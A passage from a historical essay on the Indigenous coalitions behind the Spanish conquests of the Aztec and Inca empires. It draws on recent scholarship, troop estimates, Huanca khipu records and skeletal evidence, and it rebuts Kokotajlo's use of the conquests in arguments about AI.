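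The New Conquest History grew out of this work in the 1990s. Its historians reread the famous chronicles skeptically, search archives for new documents and study people whom earlier scholars neglected, including Indigenous conquistadors, Africans and women. One is Don Gonzalo Matzatzin Moctezuma, an Indigenous ruler who chose to ally with the Spaniards. The Crown later named him a captain for conquering a series of towns to the south. Matthew Restall and Michel Oudijk, who reconstructed his career, suggest that much of what others call the Spanish conquest was a rearrangement of power within central Mexico after Tenochtitlan fell.

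Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) made the approach famous. Restall denied that a few exceptional men had carried out the conquests, that the Spaniards were superior and that they had finished conquering in the sixteenth century. Publishers Weekly summed up his view of the fighting as "in many respects a civil war between natives". In an afterword to the 2021 edition, he conceded that he had trusted Díaz and Sahagún too much. He also regretted the phrase "native allies", because Indigenous leaders had often formed the alliances themselves.

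In *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018), Restall went further and portrayed Cortés as a man of ordinary abilities whom others often steered. He argued, for example, that the Tlaxcalans manipulated Cortés into the massacre at Cholula because that city had abandoned its alliance with them for one with the Aztecs. He also noted that nothing the Spanish captains wrote during their 235 days in Tenochtitlan before open war survives, although Cortés was a former notary with a strong motive to document his conduct. Restall inferred that Moctezuma had the Spaniards in his power for most of that time, contrary to the usual chronology, in which they seized him within about a week.

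Restall also put the number of Spaniards who landed in Mexico before the city fell at between 2,600 and 3,000, compared with roughly 2,000 in other estimates. About two-thirds of them died. Even with this higher count, he estimated that only one in 200 of the soldiers attacking the Aztecs was a Spaniard.

For most of five centuries, historians have asked how a small group of Spaniards defeated the armies of huge empires. In a 2024 essay in the *Latin American Research Review*, Dyck calls this question "misleading". It credits one small part of a coalition with what the whole coalition achieved. The books he reviews instead examine how such varied people came to fight together and what each group wanted.

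### How far the revision goes

Some critics think Restall portrayed the Spaniards as too ordinary. In *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a review of *Seven Myths*, the art historian Samuel Edgerton objected that by the same reasoning Michelangelo was unexceptional, since some other artist could have painted the Sistine Chapel ceiling. The comparison is not entirely fair, because several captains besides Cortés won wars with similar methods. But a method that many Spaniards shared could still have given them an advantage over their opponents. Kalil and Fernandes, who are sympathetic to the new work, also find that some of it merely reverses the roles, with gullible Spaniards in place of gullible Indigenous people.

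Enrigue's main complaint in The New York Review of Books is that Restall ignores several Spanish eyewitnesses who testified that Moctezuma had accepted some kind of vassalage. Their accounts agree on the basic facts, even where the witnesses were trying to incriminate Cortés. Their testimony makes it less likely that Cortés invented the submission outright. However, even his Spanish enemies benefited from the idea that the war had been lawful, and they may have mistaken a courteous speech for a surrender. In Huber and Schwaller's volume, Miguel Pastrana Flores argues that the kind of submission the Spaniards described was incompatible with Nahua ideas of government.

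Events after the victory pose a more serious problem for the revision. Enrigue regards Texcoco and Tlaxcala as the real victors of 1521, yet the Spaniards, who had lost most of their men, went on to impose their language and government. Huber and Schwaller warn that "Spanish-Aztec War", the name Restall prefers, conceals some 300 years of colonial presence. They also point out that emphasizing Indigenous allies can shift blame for the harm from the invaders to the people who helped them. A few revisionists even doubt that Spain really conquered these societies. The evidence that Indigenous armies did most of the fighting does not settle that question, because it does not show who ruled afterwards.

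Historians have disputed the story that a few men beat an empire, but none appears to have published a reply to its use in arguments about AI. Kokotajlo had already taken the Indigenous allies into account, so the New Conquest History mainly challenges his assumption that Cortés was using them, rather than that they were using him.

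## The Indigenous coalition that took Tenochtitlan

The army that besieged Tenochtitlan in 1521 took two years to assemble. The groups in it joined at different times and for different reasons, and several had fought Cortés first. Local rulers made the decisive move in most of these alliances, and Cortés made it in a few.

### Cempoala

Cortés found his first allies among the Totonacs of Cempoala, a city near the Gulf coast that was subject to Tenochtitlan. Some of Moctezuma's officials arrived there in the summer of 1519, while Cortés was in the area. Historians usually call them tribute collectors, but de Rojas (2007), in *La nobleza indígena de México ante la conquista española*, thinks it was the wrong season for tribute and that they came to ask why the city's ruler had received strangers without permission. Cortés persuaded the ruler to arrest them, then secretly freed two and sent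 them to Moctezuma with a message of friendship.

The Mexica considered such an arrest grounds for war, so the ruler of Cempoala had to stay with Cortés or face punishment. According to *Los aliados de Cortés en la conquista de México* (Bueno Bravo, 2015), Moctezuma was preparing to send troops from the capital but held them back when the freed officials delivered their message. He did use a nearby garrison to attack the Totonacs, who demanded Cortés's help in exchange for warriors and advice about other allies.

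This is the clearest case of Cortés manipulating an ally, but it gained him few fighters. When he marched inland in August, he took 40 or 50 warriors and 200 porters from Cempoala, according to *Timing and the Conquest of Mexico* by the anthropologist Hassig (2016). Historians disagree about whose idea it was to approach Tlaxcala. Bueno Bravo credits the Totonacs, while de Rojas writes that the Totonacs were Tlaxcala's enemies and warned Cortés against going.

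### Tlaxcala's war and alliance

By 1519 Tlaxcala was losing its long war with the Aztec Empire. Moctezuma had surrounded Tlaxcala and cut off its trade, so its people went without salt. The war was more than the ritual combat for taking captives that some historians have described. *The Aztec Empire*, Gardiner's article in an undergraduate history journal, cites evidence of battles in 1503, 1506 and 1517 with casualties in the thousands.

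The Tlaxcalans attacked Cortés when he crossed their border on 2 September. In one early clash they pretended to retreat and led the Spaniards toward a hidden force of about 3,000 men. Spaniards later claimed to have killed 20 or 25 opponents for each man they lost. HistoryNet rejects that ratio as an exaggeration by men who hoped for land and money from the Crown.

Hassig describes the fighting as a stalemate. The Tlaxcalans had far more men, but only those in front could use their weapons, and Spanish crossbows and guns broke up their ranks. The Spaniards had too few men to charge into the gaps. They could defend themselves for a while, but they had lost more than 45 men and almost run out of food. Hassig thinks the Tlaxcalans could soon have destroyed them by continuing to fight.

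Cortés presented the alliance as the result of his victory, whereas Hassig has no doubt that the Tlaxcalans initiated it. Bueno Bravo reports that Cortés had asked for peace as many as five times, so he clearly wanted an agreement, but the Tlaxcalans were in a position to refuse. One faction wanted to kill the Spaniards. The other prevailed, and historians have suggested several reasons:

- Hassig thinks the Tlaxcalans had seen what Spanish weapons did to their own ranks. Aztec and Tlaxcalan armies fought with similar equipment and rarely broke each other's lines. With a few Spaniards to open a gap, thousands of Tlaxcalans could pour through it.
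- Bueno Bravo stresses the danger of refusing. Moctezuma's ambassadors were already talking to Cortés, and the Tlaxcalans feared that he would join the empire against them.
- De Rojas suggests that news of Cempoala's revolt may have arrived during the fighting. The Totonacs marching with Cortés had looked like soldiers of the empire, but the revolt made them possible friends.

Tlaxcala's lords invited Cortés into their city on 23 September. According to HistoryNet, about 2,000 Tlaxcalan warriors, porters, guides and cooks went on with him to Tenochtitlan, and the Totonacs had gone home by then. Hassig attributes the small number of Tlaxcalans partly to the farming season, when most men were needed in the fields.

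### Who wanted the massacre at Cholula?

Cortés left on 10 October for Cholula, a former ally of Tlaxcala that had recently gone over to the Aztecs. There he accused the city's leaders of plotting to kill the Spaniards, gathered them in the main courtyard and had his men slaughter them. Hassig says the dead included the ruler and hundreds of nobles, while Cortés reported more than 3,000 killed.

The early accounts conflict even over why Cortés went there. Bueno Bravo finds that Cortés and two later writers said Moctezuma's envoys had urged him to go. Andrés de Tapia, a Spaniard who was with Cortés, said the idea was Tlaxcala's, as did the Tlaxcalan historian Muñoz Camargo and Sahagún. Bueno Bravo takes the alleged plot seriously. She thinks that Moctezuma wanted to see how horses and cannon performed in city streets, and that he kept his troops out of sight so he could deny involvement.

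Hassig thinks the Tlaxcalans probably prompted the massacre, because it would test whether Cortés would kill for them and could return Cholula to their side. By the following August, men from Cholula were fighting beside the Tlaxcalans. That outcome suited Tlaxcala, which makes Hassig's explanation plausible but does not prove that the Tlaxcalans planned it. The story of a Cholulan plot is also suspect, because it gave Cortés an excuse for killing people who had let him into their city.

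### July 1520

The alliance faced its hardest test after the Mexica drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan. The survivors reached Tlaxcalan territory in the second week of July 1520 without their cannon. The people of the first town they reached fed them, but this time wanted gold in return.

The lords of Tlaxcala and of neighboring Huexotzinco considered making peace with the Mexica, perhaps by handing over the Spaniards. They decided to keep their alliance with the Spaniards, and Bueno Bravo thinks they did so because they had prospered under it. Tlaxcalans later claimed that Cortés had promised them freedom from tribute, a share of the spoils and control of neighboring towns, including Cholula. The exact bargain is uncertain because no written agreement from 1520 is known, and the Tlaxcalans who recalled these terms were by then asking the Crown for privileges.

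Next, in August, the allies attacked Tepeaca, a target that suited Tlaxcala as well as Cortés. It was a nearby center of trade that supplied the empire with much wealth. About 4,000 warriors from Tlaxcala, Huexotzinco and Cholula took part. More victories followed in the surrounding towns, and ships brought Cortés new weapons and horses.

### The split in Texcoco and the lake cities

Texcoco was the second city of the empire, and its royal family had been divided since its ruler died in 1515. Moctezuma backed one son, Cacama, over his half-brothers Coanacoch and Ixtlilxochitl. De Rojas explains that all three had high-ranking Mexica mothers, so none had an obviously better claim. When Cacama died in 1520, Coanacoch succeeded him, and Ixtlilxochitl was passed over again. Ixtlilxochitl had his own army and had been on good terms with Tlaxcala before Cortés arrived. He now joined the march on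 the Aztec capital.

When the coalition reached Texcoco on 31 December 1520, Coanacoch fled across the lake to Tenochtitlan with many of his people. Cortés gained a secure base on the shore without a battle. The lords of three of Texcoco's subject towns, Coatlichan, Huexotla and Atenco, then joined him, although the Mexica had offered them inducements to stay loyal. The lords handed over the Mexica envoys to prove their sincerity.

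Cities kept defecting to Cortés even after he suffered defeats. Early in 1521 he attacked Iztapalapa, a city built partly in the lake, and the defenders broke a dike and nearly drowned his army. Soon afterwards, Otumba and four other cities joined him in exchange for protection against the Mexica. Chalco, which controlled the road to the coast, also changed sides. Cortés could not spare enough men to defend it, so he arranged for his Indigenous allies to protect one another.

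Other cities held out much longer. Xochimilco fought the coalition for three days in April. But during the siege, Iztapalapa and five other lake communities (Huitzilopochco, Mexicaltzingo, Culhuacan, Mixquic and Cuitlahuac) abandoned Tenochtitlan. The city's canoes and causeways had connected it to these communities, whose people now helped starve it.

### Why the empire's subjects could leave

The Aztec Empire took few resources to run because it left local rulers in place. Gardiner argues that it held together through profitable trade and the threat of terrible punishment, and made little effort to win its subjects' loyalty. Local rulers also kept their own warriors, so one who changed sides could bring an army with him. The Mexica had no large standing army to watch their subjects. They called up most of their soldiers for seasonal campaigns, usually between the December harvest and the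 April planting.

Local rivalries also gave outsiders openings. Rulers had several wives and many sons, and the Mexica often decided which son inherited, leaving disappointed brothers with good claims. Some communities cared less about independence than about outranking their neighbors. De Rojas gives the example of Tepeaca, which had helped the Aztecs conquer its own region decades earlier. The Aztecs rewarded Tepeaca with the regional market and authority over Cuauhtinchan, previously the more important town.

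Tenochtitlan had itself risen to power through a coalition. Until 1428 its people, the Mexica, paid tribute to the city of Azcapotzalco. When a disputed succession divided Azcapotzalco's rulers, the Mexica gathered allies, defeated the city and replaced it as the leading power. People who joined a coalition against Tenochtitlan in 1520 therefore had a familiar precedent.

Moctezuma had made matters worse by raising taxes and tightening control over the provinces, according to Bueno Bravo. Then, in 1520, Tenochtitlan lost two rulers within about six months, the second to smallpox. A new ruler normally had to go to war to reassert his authority over the tributaries, and neither successor had time. Cuauhtémoc offered the tributaries a year of tax relief, but many left anyway.

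### A model of one city's choice

A simple model shows why such defections can spread. Suppose a subject city is deciding whether to join the coalition, which has a chance *p* of winning. If the city joins and the coalition wins, it gains *B*, which might be an end to tribute, a share of the plunder and power over a neighbor. If it joins and the coalition loses, it suffers *C*, the revenge of the Mexica. If it stays loyal and the coalition wins, it suffers *L*, the losses of being on the defeated side. If it stays loyal and the empire survives, it gains and loses nothing.

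On average, joining is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, and staying loyal is worth −*pL*. The city does better by joining when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C* + *L*)

With *B* = 2, *C* = 6 and *L* = 4, the city should join once the coalition has more than a 50% chance of winning. If the coalition can protect it well enough to reduce *C* to 3, a chance of just over 33% is enough. Otumba bargained for protection, which may be why it joined after a defeat.

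Each city that joins also makes victory more likely, which gives the others more reason to join. Suppose five cities will join when the chance of victory exceeds 25%, 35%, 45%, 55% and 65% respectively, and each adds ten percentage points. If the coalition starts with a 30% chance, the first city joins and raises it to 40%. That is enough for the second city, which raises it to 50%, and so on until all five have joined and the chance is 80%. If the coalition starts with a 20% chance, no city joins.

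These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a small addition of strength could have a large effect. An outsider who adds ten points at the start ultimately adds sixty. But the outsider needs cities that are already close to leaving. If the second city would not defect below 45%, the process would stop after the first defection.

By this reasoning, Tlaxcala was the easiest member to recruit. The Mexica were already attacking it, so joining exposed it to little extra punishment. Cempoala was in a similar position once its ruler had arrested Moctezuma's officials. The lake cities had more to lose and were much more exposed to Mexica reprisals, and several didn't join until the siege had begun. The model is less useful for Texcoco, because it treats a city as a single decision-maker. Texcoco's princes chose opposite sides, and a pretender might join even a risky coalition if it offered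 his only chance of the throne.

### The size of the two armies

Kokotajlo (2020) put Cortés's force for the final assault at about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. The Spaniards alone would have been outnumbered by between 80 and 300 to one. With their allies included, the ratio ranges from almost four defenders per attacker to two and a half attackers per defender, so the estimates don't establish which side was larger.

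From Cortés's letters, De Rojas counts 600 Spaniards in the three columns that set out in May 1521, including 87 horsemen, 53 crossbowmen and gunners, and 460 other foot soldiers. More than 75,000 Indigenous warriors went with them. Hassig similarly estimates 20,000 to 25,000 allies in each column. More Spaniards served on the brigantines, and more allies arrived during the siege. Cortés wrote that he had about 900 Spaniards and more than 150,000 allies by the last days of the siege.

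The number of defenders is harder to estimate. Gardiner cites a population of 150,000 to 200,000 for Tenochtitlan before the war. If about a quarter were men able to fight, the city itself could have raised 37,500 to 50,000 warriors. Refugees and loyal towns would have added to that number, and smallpox would have reduced it. Kokotajlo's upper figure of 300,000 exceeds the city's entire population and seems much too high for the siege.

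| Attackers counted | Attackers | Defenders | Attackers per defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's range, Spaniards only | 1,000 | 80,000–300,000 | 0.003–0.013 |
| Kokotajlo's range, whole coalition | 81,000–201,000 | 80,000–300,000 | 0.27–2.5 |
| Cortés's three columns, May 1521 | 75,600 | 37,500–50,000 | 1.5–2.0 |
| Cortés's total, last days of the siege | 150,900 | 37,500–50,000 | 3.0–4.0 |

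The last two rows are rough, since Cortés was estimating his allies and the number of defenders depends on an assumption about the population. But they suggest that the coalition outnumbered the defenders, perhaps by a wide margin towards the end. Spaniards made up less than 1% of the coalition. This supports the reply that the stronger side won.

Some Indigenous sources give far higher numbers. Fernando de Alva Ixtlilxochitl, a chronicler descended from the Texcocan prince, credited Texcoco with 200,000 warriors and the Tlaxcalans and their neighbors with another 300,000. De Rojas treats these totals as a sign that the allies were very numerous rather than as a count, and suspects Ixtlilxochitl of exaggerating his ancestor's role.

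Numbers also counted for less in battle than the table implies. The attackers advanced along narrow causeways, where few men could fight at once. A larger army could still replace tired and wounded men and keep attacking day after day.

### Food, transport and engineering

The allies also did most of the labor that made a long siege possible. After carpenters prepared the brigantines' timbers in Tlaxcala, more than 8,000 porters carried them over the mountains to Texcoco, and another 2,000 carried food. Cortés wrote that over 20,000 warriors guarded the convoy. At Texcoco the builders worked away from the lake, out of reach of Mexica canoes, so laborers had to dig a canal to launch the ships. Bueno Bravo reports that 8,000 people worked on the launch for fifty days. Those 400,000 days of labor would have occupied all 900 Spaniards for more than fourteen months.

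Cortés counted about 3,000 allied canoes, carrying 10,000 to 12,000 people, alongside the brigantines. On land, work parties filled the gaps that the Mexica cut in the causeways. Alva Ixtlilxochitl put these laborers at 50,000, though his numbers are again suspect. Other allies cooked, scouted and spied. According to Stefan Rinke's history of the war, which Dyck reviews, some allies froze or died of thirst on the marches.

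Food was an even greater problem because the siege began at planting time. The allies' farmland was safe behind the army, while the Mexica had lost access to most of theirs, but the allied men at the siege could not work their fields. Hassig concludes that the allies bore almost the entire burden of continuing the campaign into the rainy season.

### Who used whom?

Historians disagree about whether Cortés exploited divisions in Mexico or Indigenous leaders exploited him. Hassig has long taken the second view. In an earlier book that de Rojas quotes, he argued that Cortés had some grasp of local politics, but not in enough detail to choose which factions to support. In his view, only Indigenous people knew that much, and they directed men and supplies to the Spaniards for their own purposes. In *Timing and the Conquest of Mexico*, Hassig adds that Indigenous leaders probably commanded whenever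 large forces fought. The essay collection *Indian Conquistadors*, edited by Laura Matthew and Michel Oudijk, also treats Indigenous fighters as conquerors in their own right.

The allies' behavior often supports this view. In 1520 Cortés asked Tlaxcala for 4,000 warriors against Narváez, and the Tlaxcalans refused because their quarrel was with the Aztecs. They fought for him at Tepeaca, where they had something to gain. When Tenochtitlan fell, Cortés complained that he could not stop the allies from looting it, since he had 900 Spaniards and they had more than 150,000 men.

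But Cortés had more influence over his allies than one would expect from those numbers. When smallpox killed one of Tlaxcala's rulers, Cortés put the dead man's young son in his place and appointed friendly nobles as regents. During the siege, the Tlaxcalan commander Xicotencatl left the army, and Cortés had him hanged for desertion. Hassig suspects that Xicotencatl was going home for the planting season, and that Cortés used the execution to frighten other reluctant allies.

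Hassig also finds that Cortés hid a serious risk from his Indigenous allies. His gunpowder came by sea, and he knew that hurricanes would soon stop the ships. The allies had no experience of ocean sailing and apparently did not realize that he might run out. Cortés therefore had reason to hurry, and he persuaded them to keep fighting through the season when they would usually have gone home. By the end he was so short of powder that he let one of his men build a catapult, which failed.

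The Spaniards and their Indigenous allies were using each other, and neither could easily have won alone. Tlaxcala had resisted the empire for decades without coming close to overthrowing it. It had fewer warriors than the Aztecs, and attacking would have drawn them away from their fortifications. According to Hassig, Aztec armies were still beating the Indigenous allies inside Tenochtitlan near the end of the siege, unless Spanish guns first broke up the Aztec ranks. The Spaniards also supplied ships that could control much of the lake.

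The Spanish may also have supplied a leader whom rival cities could accept. Unlike the local rulers, Cortés had no part in the old feuds, and to defend Chalco he brought together communities that might not have trusted one another. It is hard to measure how much this mattered, because most of the defections came after smallpox and the deaths of several rulers had already weakened the empire.

The coalition's history weakens Kokotajlo's claim that diplomatic cunning explains much of the Spaniards' success. Cortés did outwit the ruler of Cempoala, but part of his skill was accepting offers that other people had good reasons to make. Tlaxcala chose to spare him, Ixtlilxochitl had his own reasons for fighting, and Otumba asked Cortés for protection.

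The Indigenous allies did not expect to put themselves under Spanish rule. Carballo argues that they misjudged the outcome because they expected the indirect control they were used to, but Spain was beginning to govern its American subjects directly. Tlaxcala, which had done more than any other ally to bring the Spaniards to power, spent the rest of the century defending its partial autonomy against them.

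## The Inca civil war and Pizarro's Andean allies

Pizarro reached the Andes just as two half-brothers finished a war for the Inca throne. The losing side wanted help against the winner, and several subject peoples wanted help ending Inca rule.

### Heirs and royal estates

The Incas had no fixed rule of succession. A ruler usually chose a son by his principal wife, but he could choose a younger son over an older one, and his choice held only if enough of Cuzco's nobility accepted it. Huayna Capac, who became Sapa Inca as a boy in the 1490s, survived two attempts to replace him.

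Property made these disputes worse. Each ruler's descendants, apart from the son who took the throne, formed a royal kin group called a panaca. The panaca kept the dead ruler's mummy, brought it out for ceremonies and lived off the palaces, fields and servants he had owned. A new Sapa Inca therefore inherited the office but had to acquire estates of his own. By 1530 Cuzco had about ten panacas, and each stood to gain if the ruler's mother was one of its members.

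Huayna Capac died in the north between about 1524 and 1528, probably in an epidemic. Ninan Cuyuchi, his son and chosen heir, died at almost the same time. Nobles in Cuzco installed another son, Huáscar, while Atahualpa stayed near Quito with their father's veteran army and its best generals, Chalcuchima, Quizquiz and Rumiñahui. Huáscar then turned many of his own nobles against him by executing men who had escorted his father's mummy home. The chronicler Pedro Pizarro, a cousin of the conqueror, wrote that Huáscar also talked of burying the royal mummies and taking their estates, which would have ruined much of the aristocracy.

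### The war between the brothers

Accounts of the first battles contradict each other because the Spaniards heard them afterwards from survivors of both sides. In most versions, Huáscar's army marched north and gained the support of the Cañari, a people of what is now southern Ecuador. *Sometidos al Cuzco y aliados de España* (Bravo Guerreira, 2003) notes that some chroniclers blamed a Cañari lord for starting the quarrel. Atahualpa's generals won, and he punished the Cañari with massacres. Quizquiz and Chalcuchima then fought their way south through the highlands and in 1532 captured Huáscar in a battle west of Cuzco. In the city they killed many of his wives, children and supporters. They also burned the mummy of Topa Inca, Huayna Capac's father, whose panaca had backed Huáscar.

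In November 1532 Atahualpa's victorious armies were spread along more than 1,000 kilometers of highland road. Atahualpa was at Cajamarca with tens of thousands of men. Chalcuchima held Jauja in the central highlands and Quizquiz occupied Cuzco, each with an army that historians commonly put at 30,000 or more. Both generals were controlling people who had supported Huáscar. Huáscar was a prisoner, and Atahualpa's men killed him soon after the Spaniards captured Atahualpa.

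### The march to Cuzco

The Spaniards became useful to Huáscar's faction when they executed Atahualpa in July 1533. Pizarro crowned one of Huáscar's brothers, Túpac Huallpa, who died at Jauja during the march south. Pizarro's secretary, Pedro Sancho, wrote that the people of Jauja celebrated the Spaniards' arrival because they expected to be free of the "foreigners" from Quito. When soldiers of the northern army hid in the town, residents pointed them out and helped kill them. Manco met Pizarro just outside Cuzco and offered to do everything he could to drive the men of Quito from the country. Pizarro crowned him within weeks, and Manco raised several thousand warriors to pursue Quizquiz alongside Spanish horsemen.

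Atahualpa's generals opposed Pizarro on his march to Cuzco, and his main Inca partners were the royal relatives those generals had defeated. Kokotajlo instead wrote that Pizarro took the city in alliance with some of the Inca generals.

The Spaniards also rejected offers of help. The lord of Tarma, north of Jauja, sent two envoys to offer Hernando de Soto 300 warriors. Soto took the envoys for spies, tortured them and sent them home mutilated. Bravo Guerreira thinks this explains why the Spaniards met more hostility along the road. Near Bombón, in the same region, Atahualpa's captains caught a son of Huayna Capac who was scouting for Pizarro and killed him as a traitor to his land and family.

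### Cañari, Chachapoya and Huaylas

The Cañari and the Chachapoya, a people of the forested northeastern Andes, fought hard against Topa Inca before he conquered them. Huayna Capac later moved some members of each group to Cuzco as colonists, and Atahualpa attacked both groups during the civil war. So they had reasons to resent both branches of the royal family.

As Pizarro neared Cuzco, a man named Chilche approached with three Cañari, asked which Spaniard was the captain and promised to serve the Christians until he died. About 50 Cañari and Chachapoya joined the Spaniards in the city. Diego de Trujillo, an old soldier who described the scene in 1571, added that Chilche had kept his word and was by then lord of Yucay, a valley that had been Huayna Capac's private estate. In the north, Cañari lords asked Sebastián de Benalcázar for protection against Rumiñahui and guided him to Quito. Their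 relatives in Cuzco later paid no tribute, guarded the chief magistrate's house and patrolled the streets with him at night.

Guamán, a Chachapoya lord, was Atahualpa's prisoner at Cajamarca, and Pizarro put him and his people to work as servants for the soldiers. He marched with the company as far as Huaylas, a highland valley north of Lima, then asked permission to go home. When Captain Alonso de Alvarado entered Chachapoya country with 13 men, its lords welcomed him. With their help he led 3,000 Indigenous warriors against the Chachapoya's eastern neighbors, and Guamán persuaded some of those neighbors to submit.

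Pizarro had a family tie to Huaylas. Contarhuacho, a secondary wife of Huayna Capac, governed part of the valley. Atahualpa had given Contarhuacho's daughter Quispe Sisa to Pizarro, who had two children with her.

### What the Huanca lords counted

The best-documented Andean allies lived around Jauja, in the Mantaro valley, where three communities, Hatun Xauxa, Lurin Huanca and Hanan Huanca, controlled the road between Cuzco and the central coast. Historians often call all of them Huanca. In the 1970s the historian Waldemar Espinoza Soriano published records in which their lords listed what they had supplied to the Spaniards. The lords kept such accounts on khipus, sets of knotted cords. *The Ethno-Categories of a Regional Khipu* (Murra 2024), a translation of a 1974 study, reconstructs one of these khipus from the written record.

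The lords of Hatun Xauxa distinguished gifts from loot. Their list, transcribed as Khipu Field Guide's *Memoria de lo que Sulichaque, cacique principal que fue del repartimiento*, includes the following for Pizarro's stay in 1533:

| Goods | Given by the lords | Looted by the soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Llamas and alpacas | 13,320 | 29,231 |
| Maize (fanegas) | 12,406 | 21,563 |
| Potatoes (fanegas) | 1,249 | 2,414 |
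| Quinoa (fanegas) | 124 | 2,336 |
| Garments of fine cloth | 19 | 2,216 |
| Pairs of sandals | 185 | 3,659 |

A fanega was roughly 55 liters, so the maize alone came to nearly 1.9 million liters. Pizarro's men and their servants could not have eaten that in a stay of about two weeks. Either the lords exaggerated or the soldiers emptied stores they could not use. The valley certainly had large stores. Archaeologists have counted 1,069 Inca storehouses on the slopes beside Hatun Xauxa (Perales Munguía 2016, *Periplos europeos tempranos y fiestas andinas*).

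The lords also gave Pizarro 589 men and 437 women during his stay, and said that the Spaniards took all of them away. Jerónimo Guacrapaucar, the lord of Lurin Huanca, reported in *Memoria de los indios que yo Don Jerónimo Guacrapaucar di al marquez* (Khipu Field Guide) that he had sent 826 men to meet Pizarro at Bombón and that all were "lost". Some of these men may have survived as servants, since the Hatun Xauxa lords used similar language about porters whom the soldiers kept. Guacrapaucar also said that the enemy killed 979 of his people and carried off 1,131 women in a later battle with Quizquiz.

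These records need the same caution as a conquistador's probanza. The Hatun Xauxa lords claimed to have helped kill Quizquiz on two occasions, though his own officers killed him far to the north. According to *La participación indígena durante la revuelta de Francisco Hernández Girón (1553-1554)* (Flores Núñez, 2020), the lists were presented to the high court in Lima in 1558, and the two lords' fuller petitions date from 1560 and 1561. The lords wanted rewards from the Crown, so they had reason to inflate their counts and describe their loyalty as constant. They had less reason to invent the looting, although losses could also strengthen a claim for compensation.

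Espinoza read the records as proof of a pact. In his account, the Huanca hated the Incas, offered Pizarro an alliance as soon as they heard of Atahualpa's capture, and held a great festival for Pizarro's brother Hernando when he visited in March 1533. Perales Munguía doubts that the festival was for Hernando. Chalcuchima's army was then occupying the valley, and Hatun Xauxa was an Inca ceremonial center where crowds regularly gathered for state-sponsored dancing and drinking, so the Spaniards probably arrived during a festival that had nothing to do with them. Perales Munguía also cites the historian Franklin Pease, who thought the first gifts might have followed the ordinary Andean custom of opening a relationship with a powerful stranger by giving goods and labor.

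Whatever their first gifts meant, the Huanca repeatedly fought for the Spaniards. Their lords can fairly be called allies, but many of the men who fought had little choice. When Alonso de Alvarado marched through the valley during Manco's rising, he took 532 men from Hatun Xauxa as porters and kept them in chains. When he met an Inca force on the road, he had the porters unchained so that they could fight, then made them carry loads again after they had won.

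### Manco's rising

Manco's rebellion in 1536 tested the Andean allies' support for the Spaniards. The civil war was over, and Manco, whom the Spaniards had crowned, was calling on these peoples to join him. Pizarro's brothers had chained him, insulted him and demanded gold. In May he surrounded Cuzco with an army that Spanish witnesses put at 100,000 or more.

The Spaniards in Cuzco numbered fewer than 200 and fought alongside Cañari, Chachapoya, Andean servants of the Spanish households and some Inca nobles who opposed Manco. Nobody made a reliable count of these allies, but estimates start at several hundred, so they probably outnumbered the Spaniards. They guarded the walls, foraged and took part in the recapture of Sacsayhuamán, the fortress above the city. Manco also could not keep his whole army in the field, because many of his men had to go home to plant.

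His general Quizo Yupanqui attacked Jauja on his way to Lima. There, 735 men from Hatun Xauxa fought beside 30 Spaniards, only one of whom escaped. Angry that Hatun Xauxa had helped the Spaniards, the Incas took 4,351 llamas and other animals from the community. At Lima, Hatun Xauxa provided 193 warriors and Lurin Huanca 383, and the two communities reported 13 dead between them. According to later testimony, Contarhuacho sent an army from Huaylas, and coastal peoples also fought for Pizarro. Quizo Yupanqui died leading the main assault, and his army withdrew.

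Manco had sent envoys throughout the former empire. Back in Chachapoya country, with the support of a single Spaniard, Guamán captured the envoy who came to him and executed the whole party. Pizarro rewarded him with authority over all the Chachapoya and the property the Incas had held there. But other peoples supported Manco. An Inca leader raised a revolt at Tarma, whose envoys Soto had mutilated three years before.

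Guacrapaucar listed seven further clashes with Manco or his captains. The Inca commanders accused the Huanca of helping Pizarro, and in these fights they killed about 350 people and captured 285. By 1536 it was very hard for the Huanca to reverse their 1533 decision to cooperate with the Spaniards. Even if they had come to dislike the Spaniards, they had a strong motive to keep fighting, because an Inca victory would have exposed them to worse revenge.

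### The Puruchuco skeletons

Archaeologists have found physical evidence of violence from about this time at Puruchuco-Huaquerones, on the outskirts of Lima. *Violence and weapon‐related trauma at Puruchuco‐Huaquerones, Peru* (Murphy, Gaither and colleagues, 2010) covers 258 people over the age of 15 from two cemeteries dating from about 1470 to 1540. Of these, 48 people (18.6%) had injuries that showed no healing and so had occurred around the time of death. The rate was 13.0% in the Huaquerones cemetery and 25.0% in the other, 57AS03.

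At 57AS03, researchers matched several injuries to firearms and other sixteenth-century European weapons. World Archaeology's *Incas under fire* describes one skull with fractures typical of an early, low-velocity gun and another with three small rectangular holes like those made by medieval spiked weapons. None of the skeletons had sword wounds. The magazine attributes many of the injuries to Andean maces and clubs, so the "predominance of gunshot wounds" it mentions must be only among the wounds from European weapons.

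"Several" is too vague to turn into a percentage, and soft-tissue wounds leave no mark on bone. The burials at 57AS03 were shallow and hurried, which would fit the fighting around Lima in 1536, but the date range is wide enough to include other wars. The club wounds are consistent with Andean allies having done much of the killing. Murphy also thought Spaniards might have borrowed Andean weapons, but she considered fighting between Andean communities more likely.

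### Why the Spaniards' quarrels did not save their opponents

Kokotajlo was astonished that no local ruler had played one group of Spaniards against another. At least two rulers tried.

Moctezuma's messengers told him about Narváez's fleet before Cortés knew of it, and he sent the newcomers food and gifts. Spanish accounts say Narváez promised in return to free him and arrest Cortés. Those accounts come mostly from Cortés's side, which wanted Narváez to look like a traitor, but the plan made sense because Narváez had far more men than Cortés. It failed because Cortés bribed some of Narváez's officers before he attacked. Moctezuma, under guard in Tenochtitlan, could not affect the result, and he faced a much larger Spanish force once Narváez's men changed sides.

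Manco had more freedom to act. He began his rebellion while Almagro was away in Chile. When Almagro returned in 1537 intending to take Cuzco from the Pizarros, he offered Manco a pardon and an alliance. Hernando Pizarro wrote to Manco, warning him not to trust Almagro. Manco distrusted both men. The talks collapsed, and his warriors attacked Almagro's camp. Almagro seized Cuzco without his help and crowned another son of Huayna Capac, Paullu, who brought thousands of Andean warriors to Almagro's side.

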